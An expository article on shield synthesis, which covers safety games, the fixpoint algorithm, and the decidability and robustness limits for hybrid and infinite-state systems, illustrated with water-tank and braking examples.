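# Shield synthesis for continuous and infinite-state environments

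## What a shield is and how one is computed over finitely many states

A shield is a component that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Shield synthesis builds a shield automatically from a model of the controlled system and a precise statement of what must never happen. It is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically instead of testing for them. Much of the current interest comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Controllers trained this way often perform well on average, but the training doesn't guarantee how they behave in the worst case.

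For a system with finitely many states, a short algorithm always finishes and computes the best possible shield. Robots, vehicles and power converters have infinitely many states because their positions, speeds and voltages are real numbers, and a program can too, since a counter may grow without limit. Each step of the algorithm can fail on such systems, and much of the research on them consists of ways to repair or avoid the step that failed. The finite case comes first because it shows which guarantees can be lost when there are infinitely many states.

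The plant is the physical or simulated system being controlled. The controller picks an action at each step. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome, such as wind, other traffic, or how much water the neighbours draw. The shield sits between the controller and the plant, lets safe actions through, and forbids or replaces unsafe ones.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). They attached them to hardware designs too complex to verify in full, and each shield was designed to correct an output only when necessary and as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to learning agents. The underlying mathematics is older, and *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) cites sources for it going back to Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 work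 on supervisory control.

Shields usually enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never overflows". Every violation of a safety property can be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not a safety property, because the drone might still arrive no matter how long it has wandered. It becomes one if the drone must arrive within thirty minutes.

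### The safety game

The standard construction treats control as a safety game between the controller and the environment. Cano and colleagues give a simple version with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and, for each state s and action a, a non-empty set T(s, a) of possible next states. In each turn, the controller picks an action a, and the environment picks the next state from T(s, a). The controller wins if play stays forever in F, the set of safe states.

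Shield synthesis treats the environment, such as the wind acting on a drone, as an opponent because the guarantee must hold for every outcome the model allows, not just with high probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, acknowledges that this may be overly conservative, since unlikely events count as much as likely ones.

A state can be safe even when the controller can no longer guarantee safety afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge because past some point nothing the driver does will keep it from going over, even though it is still on solid ground. The relevant set is therefore the winning region W, the subset of F from which the controller can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. Control theorists call this set the largest controlled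 invariant set, or the viability kernel.

The tool for finding W is an operation on sets of states, the controlled predecessor:

CPre(X) = { s ∈ S : there is an action a with T(s, a) ⊆ X }

These are the states from which some action keeps every possible next state inside X. The controller has to commit to one action, and that same action has to work for every outcome.

### The algorithm

1. Start with all the safe states: W₀ = F.
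2. Keep only the states that have an action guaranteed to stay inside the current set: Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ).
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing. The set that remains is W.
4. In each state s of W, allow exactly the actions a for which T(s, a) ⊆ W.

One round is not always enough, because removing one state can mean that a neighbouring state must be removed too. An action that looked safe at the start may lead to a state that has just been removed.

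This procedure is correct because it removes exactly the states from which the environment can force a violation. If a state is removed in round i, then whatever the controller does there, the environment can reach a state that was already lost. Applying the same argument to each earlier round shows that the environment can force a violation within i steps. A state that survives to the end has an action whose outcomes all survive, so the controller can stay safe forever by choosing such an action in each state it reaches. Step 4 forbids nothing needlessly, because a forbidden action has at least one outcome outside W, where the environment can force a violation, and a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

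By a classical result, the allowed actions depend only on the current state, not on how play reached it. The finished shield can therefore be a lookup table. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis on shielding and related methods, restates this result and the fact that there is only one maximal set of permissions.

A good implementation of this computation keeps a list of newly lost states and works backwards from them, deleting the actions that might lead there, rather than recomputing the whole set in each round. As Cano and colleagues observe, it can delete each action from each state at most once, so it must stop. Bloem and colleagues give the running time as linear in the number of states plus the number of transitions between them.

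### A tank with whole-number levels

Suppose a water tank has whole-number levels and a valve with two settings. "Open" raises the level by 1 or 2, "close" lowers it by 1 or 2, and the environment determines the amount. The safe levels are 1 to 6.

| Level | "Open" may lead to | "Close" may lead to | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0, −1 | open |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 0 | open |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 1 | both |
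| 4 | 5, 6 | 3, 2 | both |
| 5 | 6, 7 | 4, 3 | close |
| 6 | 7, 8 | 5, 4 | close |

Every level has at least one action whose outcomes all lie between 1 and 6, so the first round removes nothing and the algorithm stops. The winning region is the whole safe set. Under this shield, the controller can choose freely only at levels 3 and 4, and has no choice at the other levels.

If the safe levels shrink to 1, 2 and 3, opening is still safe at level 1, where it leads to 2 or 3, and closing is still safe at level 3, where it leads to 2 or 1. At level 2, opening may lead to 4 and closing may lead to 0, so the first round removes level 2 and leaves {1, 3}. Opening at 1 and closing at 3 may both lead to level 2, so the second round removes levels 1 and 3 too. The set is now empty, so no shield exists. This would be easy to miss by inspection, because levels 1 and 3 each have an action that is safe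 for one step.

A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, and this one is not. No shield can be built from an empty winning region, as Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) note in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. The practical remedy is to relax the requirement if the application permits it. Here, adding one safe level is enough to make the winning region the whole set again. However, with safe levels 1 to 4, each level allows only one action, so the shield in effect determines everything the controller does.

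Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a more realistic tank. It holds 100 litres, the inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 94 to 100, and it must stay below 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres. Computing the shield took less than a second.

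The three-second rule is a requirement about the past as well as the present. Bloem and colleagues have a similar rule for a traffic light, where both roads must be red for a moment before green passes from the highway to the farm road. The algorithm works only with sets of states, so the relevant past is usually made part of the state. For the tank, a state could combine the level with how long the valve has been in its current setting. This works for any safety property that needs only a bounded memory, but it multiplies the number of states. Cano and colleagues measured the effect for a car on a grid with limits on its speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). On a grid of about 40 by 40 cells, the textbook construction, which stores the last four positions, took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory. An improved version that stores three took 1.9 seconds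 and 220 megabytes. On their largest grid with the fastest car, every method they tried exceeded the one-minute limit. According to the *Communications of the ACM* review, the best current methods can nevertheless handle environments with billions of states.

### Sound, permissive, and when to switch it on

A method is sound if its claims of safety always hold for the model it was given. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* warns that every such guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the model describes that system well.

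The tank example shows that a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose the safe levels are again 1 to 3, but the real valve only ever moves the level by 1. A shield then exists that requires "open" at level 1 and "close" at level 3, and allows either at level 2. The algorithm didn't find it because the model assumed steps of 1 or 2. Now suppose the model assumes steps of 1, but the real valve sometimes moves the level by 2. The algorithm returns the same shield, which allows "open" at level 2, and the tank can overflow at once. Because the first error only restricts the choice of actions while the second makes the shield unsafe, Alshiekh and colleagues, who replace the real environment with a coarse finite abstraction (a simpler model of it), require the abstraction to be conservative. It must include everything the real environment can do, and may include more.

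A sound shield can still make the controller pointless. On the six-level tank, a shield that forces "open" at levels 1 to 3 and "close" at levels 4 to 6 is sound, but it leaves the controller nothing to decide. A shield is permissive if it forbids few actions. The most permissive sound shield forbids only actions that can leave the winning region, and step 4 of the algorithm produces it, so finite games require no trade-off between permissiveness and soundness. A method that finds only part of the winning region can still produce a sound shield if there is always an action that keeps play inside that part, but the shield will interfere more than necessary.

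*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a pre-shield, which is active while the controller is learning, from a post-shield, which is added only after learning has ended. With a pre-shield, the controller never takes an unsafe action and learns to do well with the safe ones. A post-shield is easier to fit to an existing controller, but it overrides actions the controller learned to take without it, so performance may suffer. Cano and colleagues and the *Communications of the ACM* review use the same two terms differently, to describe the shield's position. In their usage, a pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses, and a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. Both kinds in this second sense can run during training. Synthesis is the same for both, since they use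 the same table of allowed actions.

### Where the algorithm relied on finiteness

Over finitely many states, the existence of a shield is decidable, meaning that one algorithm can determine in finite time whether a shield exists for any given plant and requirement. Decidability depended on four things.

- The states can be listed. A set of tank levels was a row of numbers, and to see whether a round had changed anything it was enough to compare two rows.
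- The possible next states can be computed, in this case by adding or subtracting 1 or 2.
- The repetition must end. Each round either removes at least one state or is the last, and a tank with six safe levels has only six to remove.
- The actions can be tried one by one, both when the algorithm tests a state and later, when the running shield needs a replacement for an action it has blocked.

If the tank has a real-valued level and a valve that opens to any angle, none of the four is guaranteed. Describing a set of levels takes a formula or a geometric shape. The next level is the solution of a differential equation, and that solution may have no usable closed form. The rounds can go on removing ever smaller sets of levels without end, and finding a safe valve angle means solving a problem with infinitely many candidates. Dividing the range of levels into a grid of cells makes the list finite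 again, so the rounds end, but somebody still has to work out which cells can follow which. For systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, Brorholt and colleagues trace that task back to an undecidable problem.

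## Which continuous safety problems an algorithm can decide

The undecidable problem is reachability, which is whether a system can ever get from its starting states to a particular set of states. A safety requirement holds exactly when the system cannot reach the unsafe states, so an algorithm for either problem also solves the other. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on how the system's variables may change. For one family of models, researchers have located the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases quite precisely.

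### Clocks, tanks and thermostats

These models, called hybrid automata, describe hybrid systems, which change both continuously and in sudden jumps. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes and some real-valued variables, and each mode has its own law for how the variables change over time. A jump to another mode may require the variables to satisfy a condition, and it may give some of them new values. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives a thermostat as an example. The room temperature x changes at the rate 30 − x when the heating is on and at the rate −x when it is off. The heating turns off at 21 degrees and on again at 19.

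In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998; first version 1995) studied laws much simpler than the thermostat's and asked how simple they must be for reachability to be decidable. The simplest model is the timed automaton, in which every variable is a clock that advances at rate 1. A jump can compare a clock with a fixed number or reset it to 0. The rule that a valve must keep each setting for three seconds fits this model, because a clock can be reset to 0 whenever the valve moves, and the valve may move again once the clock reaches 3.

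In a rectangular automaton, each variable can change at any rate within a range set by the current mode. The paper's example is a water level that rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second or falls by 2 to 4, depending on a valve. A rectangular automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's rate bounds also gives that variable a new value. The water-level example is not initialized, because moving the valve changes the rate bounds but leaves the level the same. A drifting clock whose rate stays between 0.99 and 1.01 is initialized, because its bounds never change.

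Linear hybrid automata are more general still, because their conditions and rates can use any linear inequalities, including ones that relate different variables. For example, if a′ and b′ are the rates of a and b, the constraint 1 ≤ a′ ≤ b′ ≤ 2 means that both variables grow at rates between 1 and 2 and that b grows at least as fast as a.

Rajeev Alur and David Dill had already proved reachability decidable for timed automata. The conditions compare clocks only with fixed numbers, and a change of time unit turns these into whole numbers. What can happen next then depends only on the whole-number part of each clock, up to the largest number in any condition, and on the order in which the clocks will reach their next whole numbers. That leaves finitely many cases. Henzinger and colleagues extended the result to initialized rectangular automata by translating an automaton with n variables into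 a timed automaton with 2n + 1. The translation tracks the lowest and highest values each original variable could have. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, although the running time may grow exponentially. Initialized rectangular automata can model the clocks with limited drift that many communication protocols rely on, and the verification tool HyTech has handled one such protocol from Philips audio equipment.

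Small extensions to a timed automaton can make reachability undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch is enough. A stopwatch is a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stops and keeps its value, so it is not initialized. Even with initialization, one extra variable with a constant rate other than 1 makes the problem undecidable if the automaton may compare variables with each other.

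### How a clock can store a counter

The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with finitely many instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or choose the next instruction based on whether the counter is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts. Henzinger and colleagues showed how to turn any two-counter machine into a timed automaton with one stopwatch that can reach a certain mode exactly when the machine halts.

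A clock c stores the counter value u as the reading 2^(1−u). The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the readings 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. A second clock stores the other counter in the same way.

Clocks always advance, so the automaton needs a way to preserve their values. It works in rounds of 4 time units, and every clock resets to 0 when it reaches 4. A clock with value x at the start of a round reaches 4 after 4 − x time units, resets, and has value x again when the round ends. The automaton can therefore test for zero at the start of a round, when a jump with the condition c = 2 is possible only if the counter is 0, and a jump with the condition c ≤ 1 only if it is not.

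Subtracting 1 from the counter means doubling the clock reading x. This takes three rounds and uses the stopwatch z:

1. The automaton resets z at the moment c restarts. Both then show x at the end of the round.
2. It stops z at the start of the next round and lets it run again when c reaches 4. Exactly x time units of the round remain, so z finishes at 2x.
3. It resets c when z reaches 4, which copies the new reading back into c.

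For instance, if the counter is 2, the reading is 1/2. In the second round, z stays at 1/2 for 3.5 time units, then runs for the remaining 0.5 and ends at 1, which is the reading for a counter value of 1.

To add 1, the automaton halves the reading of c by guessing and checking. It resets an auxiliary clock b at an arbitrary moment, so b can have any value at the end of the round. It then stores twice b's reading in another clock, using the same doubling method as before, and compares that clock with c by allowing the two to restart only at the same instant. If the readings differ, the run is stuck; otherwise b is half of c, and the automaton copies b into c. Wrong guesses don't affect the answer, because reachability requires only that some run reach the target.

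An algorithm that decided reachability for these automata would therefore decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which no algorithm can do. The variables never exceed 4, but they can encode unbounded counters because there are infinitely many real numbers between any two.

### What this rules out for shields

Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin (2002), in *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems*, point out that checking safety is the special case of safety control with only one action. A shield can't change anything when the controller has no choice, so one exists exactly when the plant is safe on its own. An algorithm that could tell for every rectangular automaton whether a shield exists would therefore decide reachability too, which is impossible. No algorithm can always compute the winning region in a form that lets one check whether it contains the starting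 state, either.

Some rectangular automata, such as the water tank, are easy to control. But the class as a whole is undecidable, so any exact method must fail to give an answer on some inputs. Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli (2011) give such a method in *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata*. It follows the algorithm for finite games, with finite unions of polyhedra in place of lists of states. Each round ends, but the rounds may go on forever. If they stop, the answer is correct. The paper also reports that an earlier procedure for computing a single round went wrong on non-convex sets, which are likely to arise even when the original safety requirement is convex.

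### When the controller may act

The stopwatch construction depends on exact timing. The automaton must restart the stopwatch 3.5 time units into the round to double a reading of 1/2, 3.75 units in to double 1/4, 3.875 units in to double 1/8, and so on without limit. A digital controller can't do this, because it reads its sensors and acts only at regular intervals.

In *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata*, Henzinger and Kopke (1997) studied plants that evolve continuously under a controller that observes them and changes mode only at whole-number times. They proved that the states fall into finitely many groups, and that states in the same group can match each other's moves forever. This finite quotient exists for all rectangular automata, initialized or not, and makes the finite algorithm usable. The resulting synthesis algorithm takes exponential time. They also proved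 the problem EXPTIME-hard, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Suppose the water level must stay between 0 and 10 centimetres and the controller sets the valve once per second. In one second, an open valve raises the level by 1 to 3 centimetres, so opening is safe at levels up to 7. A closed valve lowers it by 2 to 4 centimetres, so closing is safe at levels of 4 or more. The shield therefore requires "open" below 4, requires "closed" above 7, and allows either from 4 to 7. The level can be any real number in the safe range, but the shield's decision depends only on how it compares with the whole numbers 4 and 7.

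Sampling doesn't make every plant tractable. Henzinger and Kopke also showed that rectangular automata form a maximal class for which this kind of synthesis is possible. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, recalls that a system can be undecidable even if it moves only in discrete steps and each step applies a piecewise affine map. Such a map divides the space into finitely many regions and uses one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. It can double or halve a variable directly, so it doesn't need a stopwatch to do arithmetic on a stored counter.

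Cassez and colleagues compared four versions of the control problem. In one, the model fixes the conditions for switching, and the controller decides only whether to switch now or let time pass, not how long to wait. If a switch is possible only before a clock reaches 100 but the model allows waiting until 200, this controller may wait too long. In another, the controller can add its own conditions, such as "switch before 100". The other two versions use sampling, either at an interval chosen in advance or at any interval that works.

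| Model | Switching conditions fixed by the model | Controller adds conditions | Known sampling interval | Unknown sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Initialized rectangular automata | decidable | undecidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Rectangular automata | undecidable | undecidable | decidable | undecidable |

The result in the last column is their own, and it holds even for timed automata. The proof again simulates a two-counter machine, but now stores each counter as the difference between two clocks. If the controller samples every 1/b time units, the automaton can simulate the machine as long as neither counter exceeds b, and it stops when a counter overflows. For any fixed b there are only finitely many cases to explore, but the machine may need arbitrarily large counters, and no algorithm can compute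 in advance how large b has to be.

Letting the controller act at any real moment avoids the choice of an interval, but Cassez and colleagues argue against it with a timed automaton that the controller must keep going round a loop. In every round the controller must spend some positive time in one of the modes, and the total over all rounds must stay below a fixed limit. A controller that can act at any moment succeeds by spending half as long in that mode as in the round before. A sampling controller spends at least one full interval there per round, so it exceeds the limit after finitely many rounds, however short the interval. The successful controller never takes more than three actions per time unit, yet no software could implement it, because the gaps between some of its actions shrink towards zero. A method that assumes control can happen at any moment may therefore report that a shield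 exists when nobody can build it.

The workable option is to fix the sampling interval before synthesis. If synthesis fails at 10 milliseconds, it may succeed at 5. For rectangular automata, synthesis at a fixed interval always finishes, so an algorithm can try every rational interval in turn. This search eventually finds an interval that works if one exists, but otherwise runs forever.

### Does undecidability come from infinite precision?

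The two-counter construction encodes a counter value of 100 as a clock reading of 2^(−99). No physical clock could hold such a number, and the slightest disturbance would change the count, so the undecidability may be a product of the idealized model. *Analysis of hybrid systems* (Fränzle, 1999) supports this view with a procedure for linear and polynomial hybrid systems that can fail only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise.

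A year later, Henzinger and Raskin showed in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* that reachability remains undecidable under two ways of making the model less precise. The first replaces single runs with tubes, which are bundles of runs with the same events in the same order at slightly different times. A mode counts as robustly reachable only if a whole tube leads there. The second uses open rectangular automata, in which every interval excludes its end points, so no condition can require exact equality.

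Their proof stores a counter in a window instead of a single number. Two events, at distances d₁ and d₂ after a marker, form the edges of the window. To add 1 to the counter, the next window, from d₃ to d₄, has to fit strictly inside the halved one:

d₁/2 < d₃ < d₄ < d₂/2

A window between two real numbers can always be made narrower without closing. A machine that halts does so after finitely many steps, so some tolerance for error remains at the end. However, the tolerance depends on the length of the computation, and nobody can compute it in advance. Henzinger and Raskin contrast this with discretization, which fixes the tolerance first and is known to restore decidability in many cases.

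Fränzle's result still holds, because it concerns a different kind of disturbance. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) restates it as follows. A system is robust if it is unsafe, or if it stays safe under noise of some positive size ε, and safety is decidable for robust systems whose state space is closed and bounded. The automaton for a machine that never halts is safe, but noise can corrupt its counters and may push it into the halting mode, so its safety need not be robust. The restriction to bounded spaces matters too, because according to the survey, polynomial differential equations can robustly imitate any computer if their variables may grow without limit. Such variables can hold large whole numbers, which can survive a little noise that would wipe out tiny fractions.

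Two searches run in parallel can decide reachability for a robust system. One follows the system forward and stops if it reaches the target. The other adds noise of size 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and checks each time whether the noisy system can reach the target. If the space is bounded, dividing it into cells that are small compared with the noise reduces each check to a search of a finite graph. If the noisy system cannot reach the target, neither can the system without noise. In a robust system, one of the two searches must succeed. For this reason, *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) describes undecidability, somewhat informally, as an artefact of a theory that always assumes exactness.

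Ratschan's *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* gives a similar guarantee for a very general class of hybrid systems in continuous time. The procedure ends on every robust instance and may run forever on the others. Ratschan argues that this covers the cases that matter in practice, since engineers usually design systems to tolerate small changes. That is plausible, but a user can't check beforehand that a system is robust, because no algorithm can decide this for hybrid automata, according to *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012). Nor can a user tell from a long run whether the procedure will eventually finish.

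*Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that proof search can decide robust safety and reachability properties of differential equations over a bounded time. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) shows that every true robust reachability property of hybrid systems has a proof, even for systems that run for an unbounded time. Blanc studies the complexity of reachability for polynomially robust systems, in which noise of size 2^(−q(n)), for some polynomial q, changes no answer for points whose description has length n. Earlier work had placed this problem in PSPACE, provided the system's map is easy to compute and doesn't stretch distances too abruptly. Blanc proved that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE.

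All these results are about reachability, but shields depend more directly on how well an algorithm can approximate the winning region. Collins (2007), in *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets*, answered this question for discrete-time systems in which the controller has no opponent. The winning region is then the viability kernel, which an algorithm can approximate as closely as one likes from outside but not, in general, from inside. A shield needs an inner approximation, because an outer one may contain states from which the controller can't stay safe. The best any method can do from inside is approximate a smaller set, the robust viability kernel.

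A plant that doubles its state x at every step and must stay between −1 and 1 is safe forever only if it starts at x = 0, so its viability kernel is that single point. Outer approximations can shrink towards this point, but the robust kernel is empty because any error in the model or the state makes the plant unsafe. Failing to compute the exact kernel matters little in a case like this, since no real controller could use it. Collins's limit applies to methods that use only approximations of the system. Algebraic methods that work with exact formulas can sometimes do better, though Collins warns that their extra results may not be physically meaningful.

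### Searching for a certificate of safety

Another approach is to look for a certificate of safety, called an inductive invariant, instead of computing the reachable states. An inductive invariant is a set that contains the starting states, excludes the bad ones, and has no step leading out of it. Anyone who has such a set can confirm safety by checking single steps. The reachable states of a safe program form an inductive invariant, but they are usually too complicated to describe, so tools look for a simpler set, such as a polyhedron. David Monniaux asked whether an algorithm can decide if an inductive invariant of a chosen shape exists.

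An algorithm can decide whether a suitable invariant exists if the invariant's shape is limited enough. Interval invariants, for example, give each variable a lower and an upper bound. The bounds are unknowns, and the requirements on the invariant become a formula about them. If the program uses real variables and polynomial conditions, a classical algorithm for formulas over the real numbers decides whether any bounds satisfy this formula. Monniaux (2018) observed in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* that this works for polyhedra in general as long as the number of faces is limited. However, these exact methods don't scale to large programs, and in practice one rarely knows how many faces will be enough.

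*On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) studies programs without conditions. Each step multiplies the program's state by one of several matrices, and the bad set is a single point. No algorithm can decide whether such a program has a semilinear invariant (a finite union of polyhedra) that excludes the bad point. For closed invariants, which include their boundary, this is true even with only two 27 by 27 matrices. The problem stays undecidable even if the bad point is a positive distance from everything the program can reach, because the difficulty comes from requiring the invariant to be semilinear.

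With only one matrix, the existence of a closed semilinear invariant is decidable, in polynomial time for any fixed number of variables. But a plainly safe program may have no such invariant. In one of the paper's examples, the program rotates a point around a circle by an angle that never brings it back to its starting position. The visited points come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle, and the only semilinear invariant that contains them is the whole plane. The circle itself would be a suitable invariant, but it isn't semilinear because it isn't made of flat pieces.

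The question took longer to settle for convex polyhedra, the family Monniaux had originally asked about. The 2018 paper proved it undecidable for programs that may use at least one quadratic condition. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) extended the result to programs that use only linear arithmetic.

Both proofs add two variables to a two-counter machine. The variable t counts the steps, and y adds up the step numbers, so the points (t, y) lie on the parabola y = t(t + 1)/2. If the machine halts, the program visits finitely many of these points, and one can build an invariant from polyhedra around them. If the machine runs forever, the program visits infinitely many. Any polyhedron that contains infinitely many of these points also contains a ray. The parabola eventually rises above every such ray, so the polyhedron includes points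 below the parabola. The program can enter the bad state from those points, so the polyhedron cannot serve as an invariant.

A polyhedron around points on the parabola also contains points above it. These are mixtures of genuine states, and the machine must not continue from them. The 2018 proof excluded them with the quadratic condition y = t(t + 1)/2. The new proof instead uses linear operations on a second pair of variables, t′ and y′, which start as copies of t and y after each machine step. The program repeatedly subtracts t′ from y′ and lowers t′ by 1, until t′ is 0. The final value of y′ is 0 for a point on the parabola, positive for a point above it, and negative for a point below it. The machine continues only from 0, and a negative value leads to the bad state.

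The actual program never leaves the parabola, so it never reaches the bad state and is safe whether or not the machine halts. The undecidable question is only whether a polyhedral invariant can prove this. Six numerical variables are enough to make it undecidable. It is decidable with one variable and open for two to five. Synthesizing a controller together with a polyhedral invariant is no easier, because it is the same problem when the controller has only one action.

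Monniaux notes that a search through all candidate polyhedra will find an invariant if there is one, because an algorithm can check each candidate. If there is none, the search continues forever. A tool that must always finish therefore has to limit the shapes it considers or sometimes stop without an answer.

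## A two-variable game: when the computation does not stop

Most synthesis tools for unbounded numbers may never finish. Many of them run the algorithm for finite games on formulas instead of lists of states, and the algorithm's rounds can then go on forever, even for a game with two variables and one decision.

The state is a pair (x, y). Each step adds y to x, and the safe states are those with x ≥ 0. Before a step the controller may set y to 0, but only when x ≥ 10. For example, x could represent a vehicle's distance from a wall in metres, y the change in that distance per step, and the reset a brake that works only at 10 metres or more. There is no opponent, because the controller's choice determines the next state.

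### Sets of states as formulas

A program cannot list all the states with x ≥ 0, but it can store the formula "x ≥ 0". Intersections, unions and complements of sets then become "and", "or" and "not". To detect whether a round has changed anything, the program uses a solver to check whether the old and new formulas are equivalent. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) uses this representation for games with finitely many locations, keeping one formula about the variables for each location.

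The controlled predecessor becomes a formula too. If X(x, y) describes a set, the states from which the controller can stay in it for one step are

CPre(X) = X(x + y, y) or (x ≥ 10 and X(x, 0))

The first part covers leaving y alone and the second covers the reset. An "or" is enough here because there are only two actions. If the controller could choose any real number, the formula would need "there is a number v such that", and an environment with infinitely many moves adds a "for every". Suppose a gust of wind also shifts x by some w between −1 and 1 in each step. Leaving y alone then keeps x ≥ 0 for one step exactly when

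for every w: if −1 ≤ w ≤ 1, then x + y + w ≥ 0

Quantifier elimination turns such a formula into an equivalent one without w, in this case x + y ≥ 1. This is always possible in linear arithmetic over the reals, and also over the integers if formulas may state that a number is divisible by a constant. The result contains only x and y, so the next round can start from it. Heim and Dimitrova (2026), in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, note that simpler solver queries can often replace elimination, but that in practice elimination is crucial for keeping formulas simple.

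The order of the quantifiers depends on who moves first. The finite construction required one action that works for every outcome. Heim and Dimitrova let the environment choose its inputs first, so their formula requires that for every input there is a good next state. A shield computed this way must observe the input before it acts.

### Ten rounds or infinitely many

The computation starts from x ≥ 0. The first round keeps the states that also satisfy x ≥ 10 or x + y ≥ 0, and after k rounds the surviving set is

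x ≥ 0 and (x ≥ 10 or x + k·y ≥ 0)

Below 10 the controller can't reset y, so k steps take x to x + k·y. The states that survive every round are

x ≥ 0 and (x ≥ 10 or y ≥ 0)

The winning region is x ≥ 10, because from there the controller can set y to 0 and keep x where it is. If y is not negative, x never falls, so the most permissive shield has to force a reset only when y is negative and the next step would take x below 10.

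Over the integers, the computation terminates. A state with x < 10 and y < 0 has x ≤ 9 and y ≤ −1, so x + 10y is negative and the tenth round removes the state if no earlier round has. Some states, such as (9, −1), last until the tenth round. The eleventh round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with the exact region even though there are infinitely many states.

Over the reals, y can be arbitrarily close to 0. The state (9, −1/100) survives 900 rounds, and a state with x just under 10 and y = −1/n survives about 10n. Some lost states therefore remain after any finite number of rounds, so the computation never reaches the limit, even though the limit can be written as a short formula.

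Stopping the computation early is unsafe. After 900 rounds the set still contains (9.99, −0.01), because 9.99 − 900 × 0.01 is positive. A shield built from that set would let the controller leave y unchanged at (10, −0.01). After that step the brakes no longer work, and x falls below 0 at step 1,001. The computed sets approach the winning region from outside, and Collins's result on viability kernels already showed why a shield can't rely on such a set.

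### Acceleration

Acceleration replaces infinitely many rounds with one proof about where repeated steps must lead. It is easiest to follow by tracking the lost states, which grow in number from round to round as the surviving set shrinks. A player's attractor is the set of states from which that player can force the play into a target. For a safety requirement, the player is the environment and the target is the set of unsafe states. The winning region is the set of all states outside the environment's attractor.

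Heim and Dimitrova's 2023 paper introduced acceleration lemmas for games. A lemma consists of a base, a step relation and a conclusion, and it says that anyone who starts in the conclusion and keeps following the step relation must eventually reach the base. For the two-variable game, with x′ and y′ for the next values, this lemma works:

- base: x < 0
- step: x′ = x + y and y′ = y
- conclusion: x < 10 and y < 0

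If x changes by the same negative amount at every step, it eventually falls below 0, however small that amount is. Each step stays within the conclusion, because x stays below 10 and y stays negative, so the argument can repeat. The controller can't avoid the step, because it can't reset y while x is below 10. The algorithm can therefore add the whole conclusion to the lost states at once. The next ordinary round adds nothing, and the computation ends with the exact winning region, over the reals as well as the integers.

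Games are harder than fixed programs because the method must check that a player can enforce the step. In Heim and Dimitrova's example, the environment picks an integer i in each round, and the controller must either add i to x or subtract it. The controller reaches its goal if x is at most 42 or if i is 0. Computing the winning states round by round gives x ≤ 42, then x ≤ 43, then x ≤ 44, and never stops. A lemma with base x ≤ 42 and step x′ < x covers all values of x at once, since the controller can always subtract a positive i or add a negative one. If choosing 0 did not end the game, the environment could choose it forever and x would never fall. The lemma would still be true of the integers, but it could not be applied because the controller could not enforce the step. To check whether a player can enforce it, the method redirects every transition that returns to the loop's starting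 location to a new end location, then computes whether the player can get there with the step relation satisfied.

Finding the lemma is the hard part. The 2023 method leaves the lemma's three components as unknowns and collects constraints on them for a solver, but these constraints can become too large. *Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025), a paper on the synthesis tool of the same name, added a method called geometric acceleration. This method measures progress by the distance to the target and ignores variables that don't change.

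The 2026 paper builds complicated lemmas from simple ones. Its lemmas have a fourth component, which describes steps that neither make nor undo progress. In one example, the controller must bring y to 0. It can lower y only when x ≤ 0 or when the environment permits it, and each time y falls, the environment gives x a new value of any size. Neither variable falls at every step, but each step can either lower y or lower x and leave y unchanged, which is enough to prove that y reaches 0. According to Heim and Dimitrova, earlier tools fail on this example.

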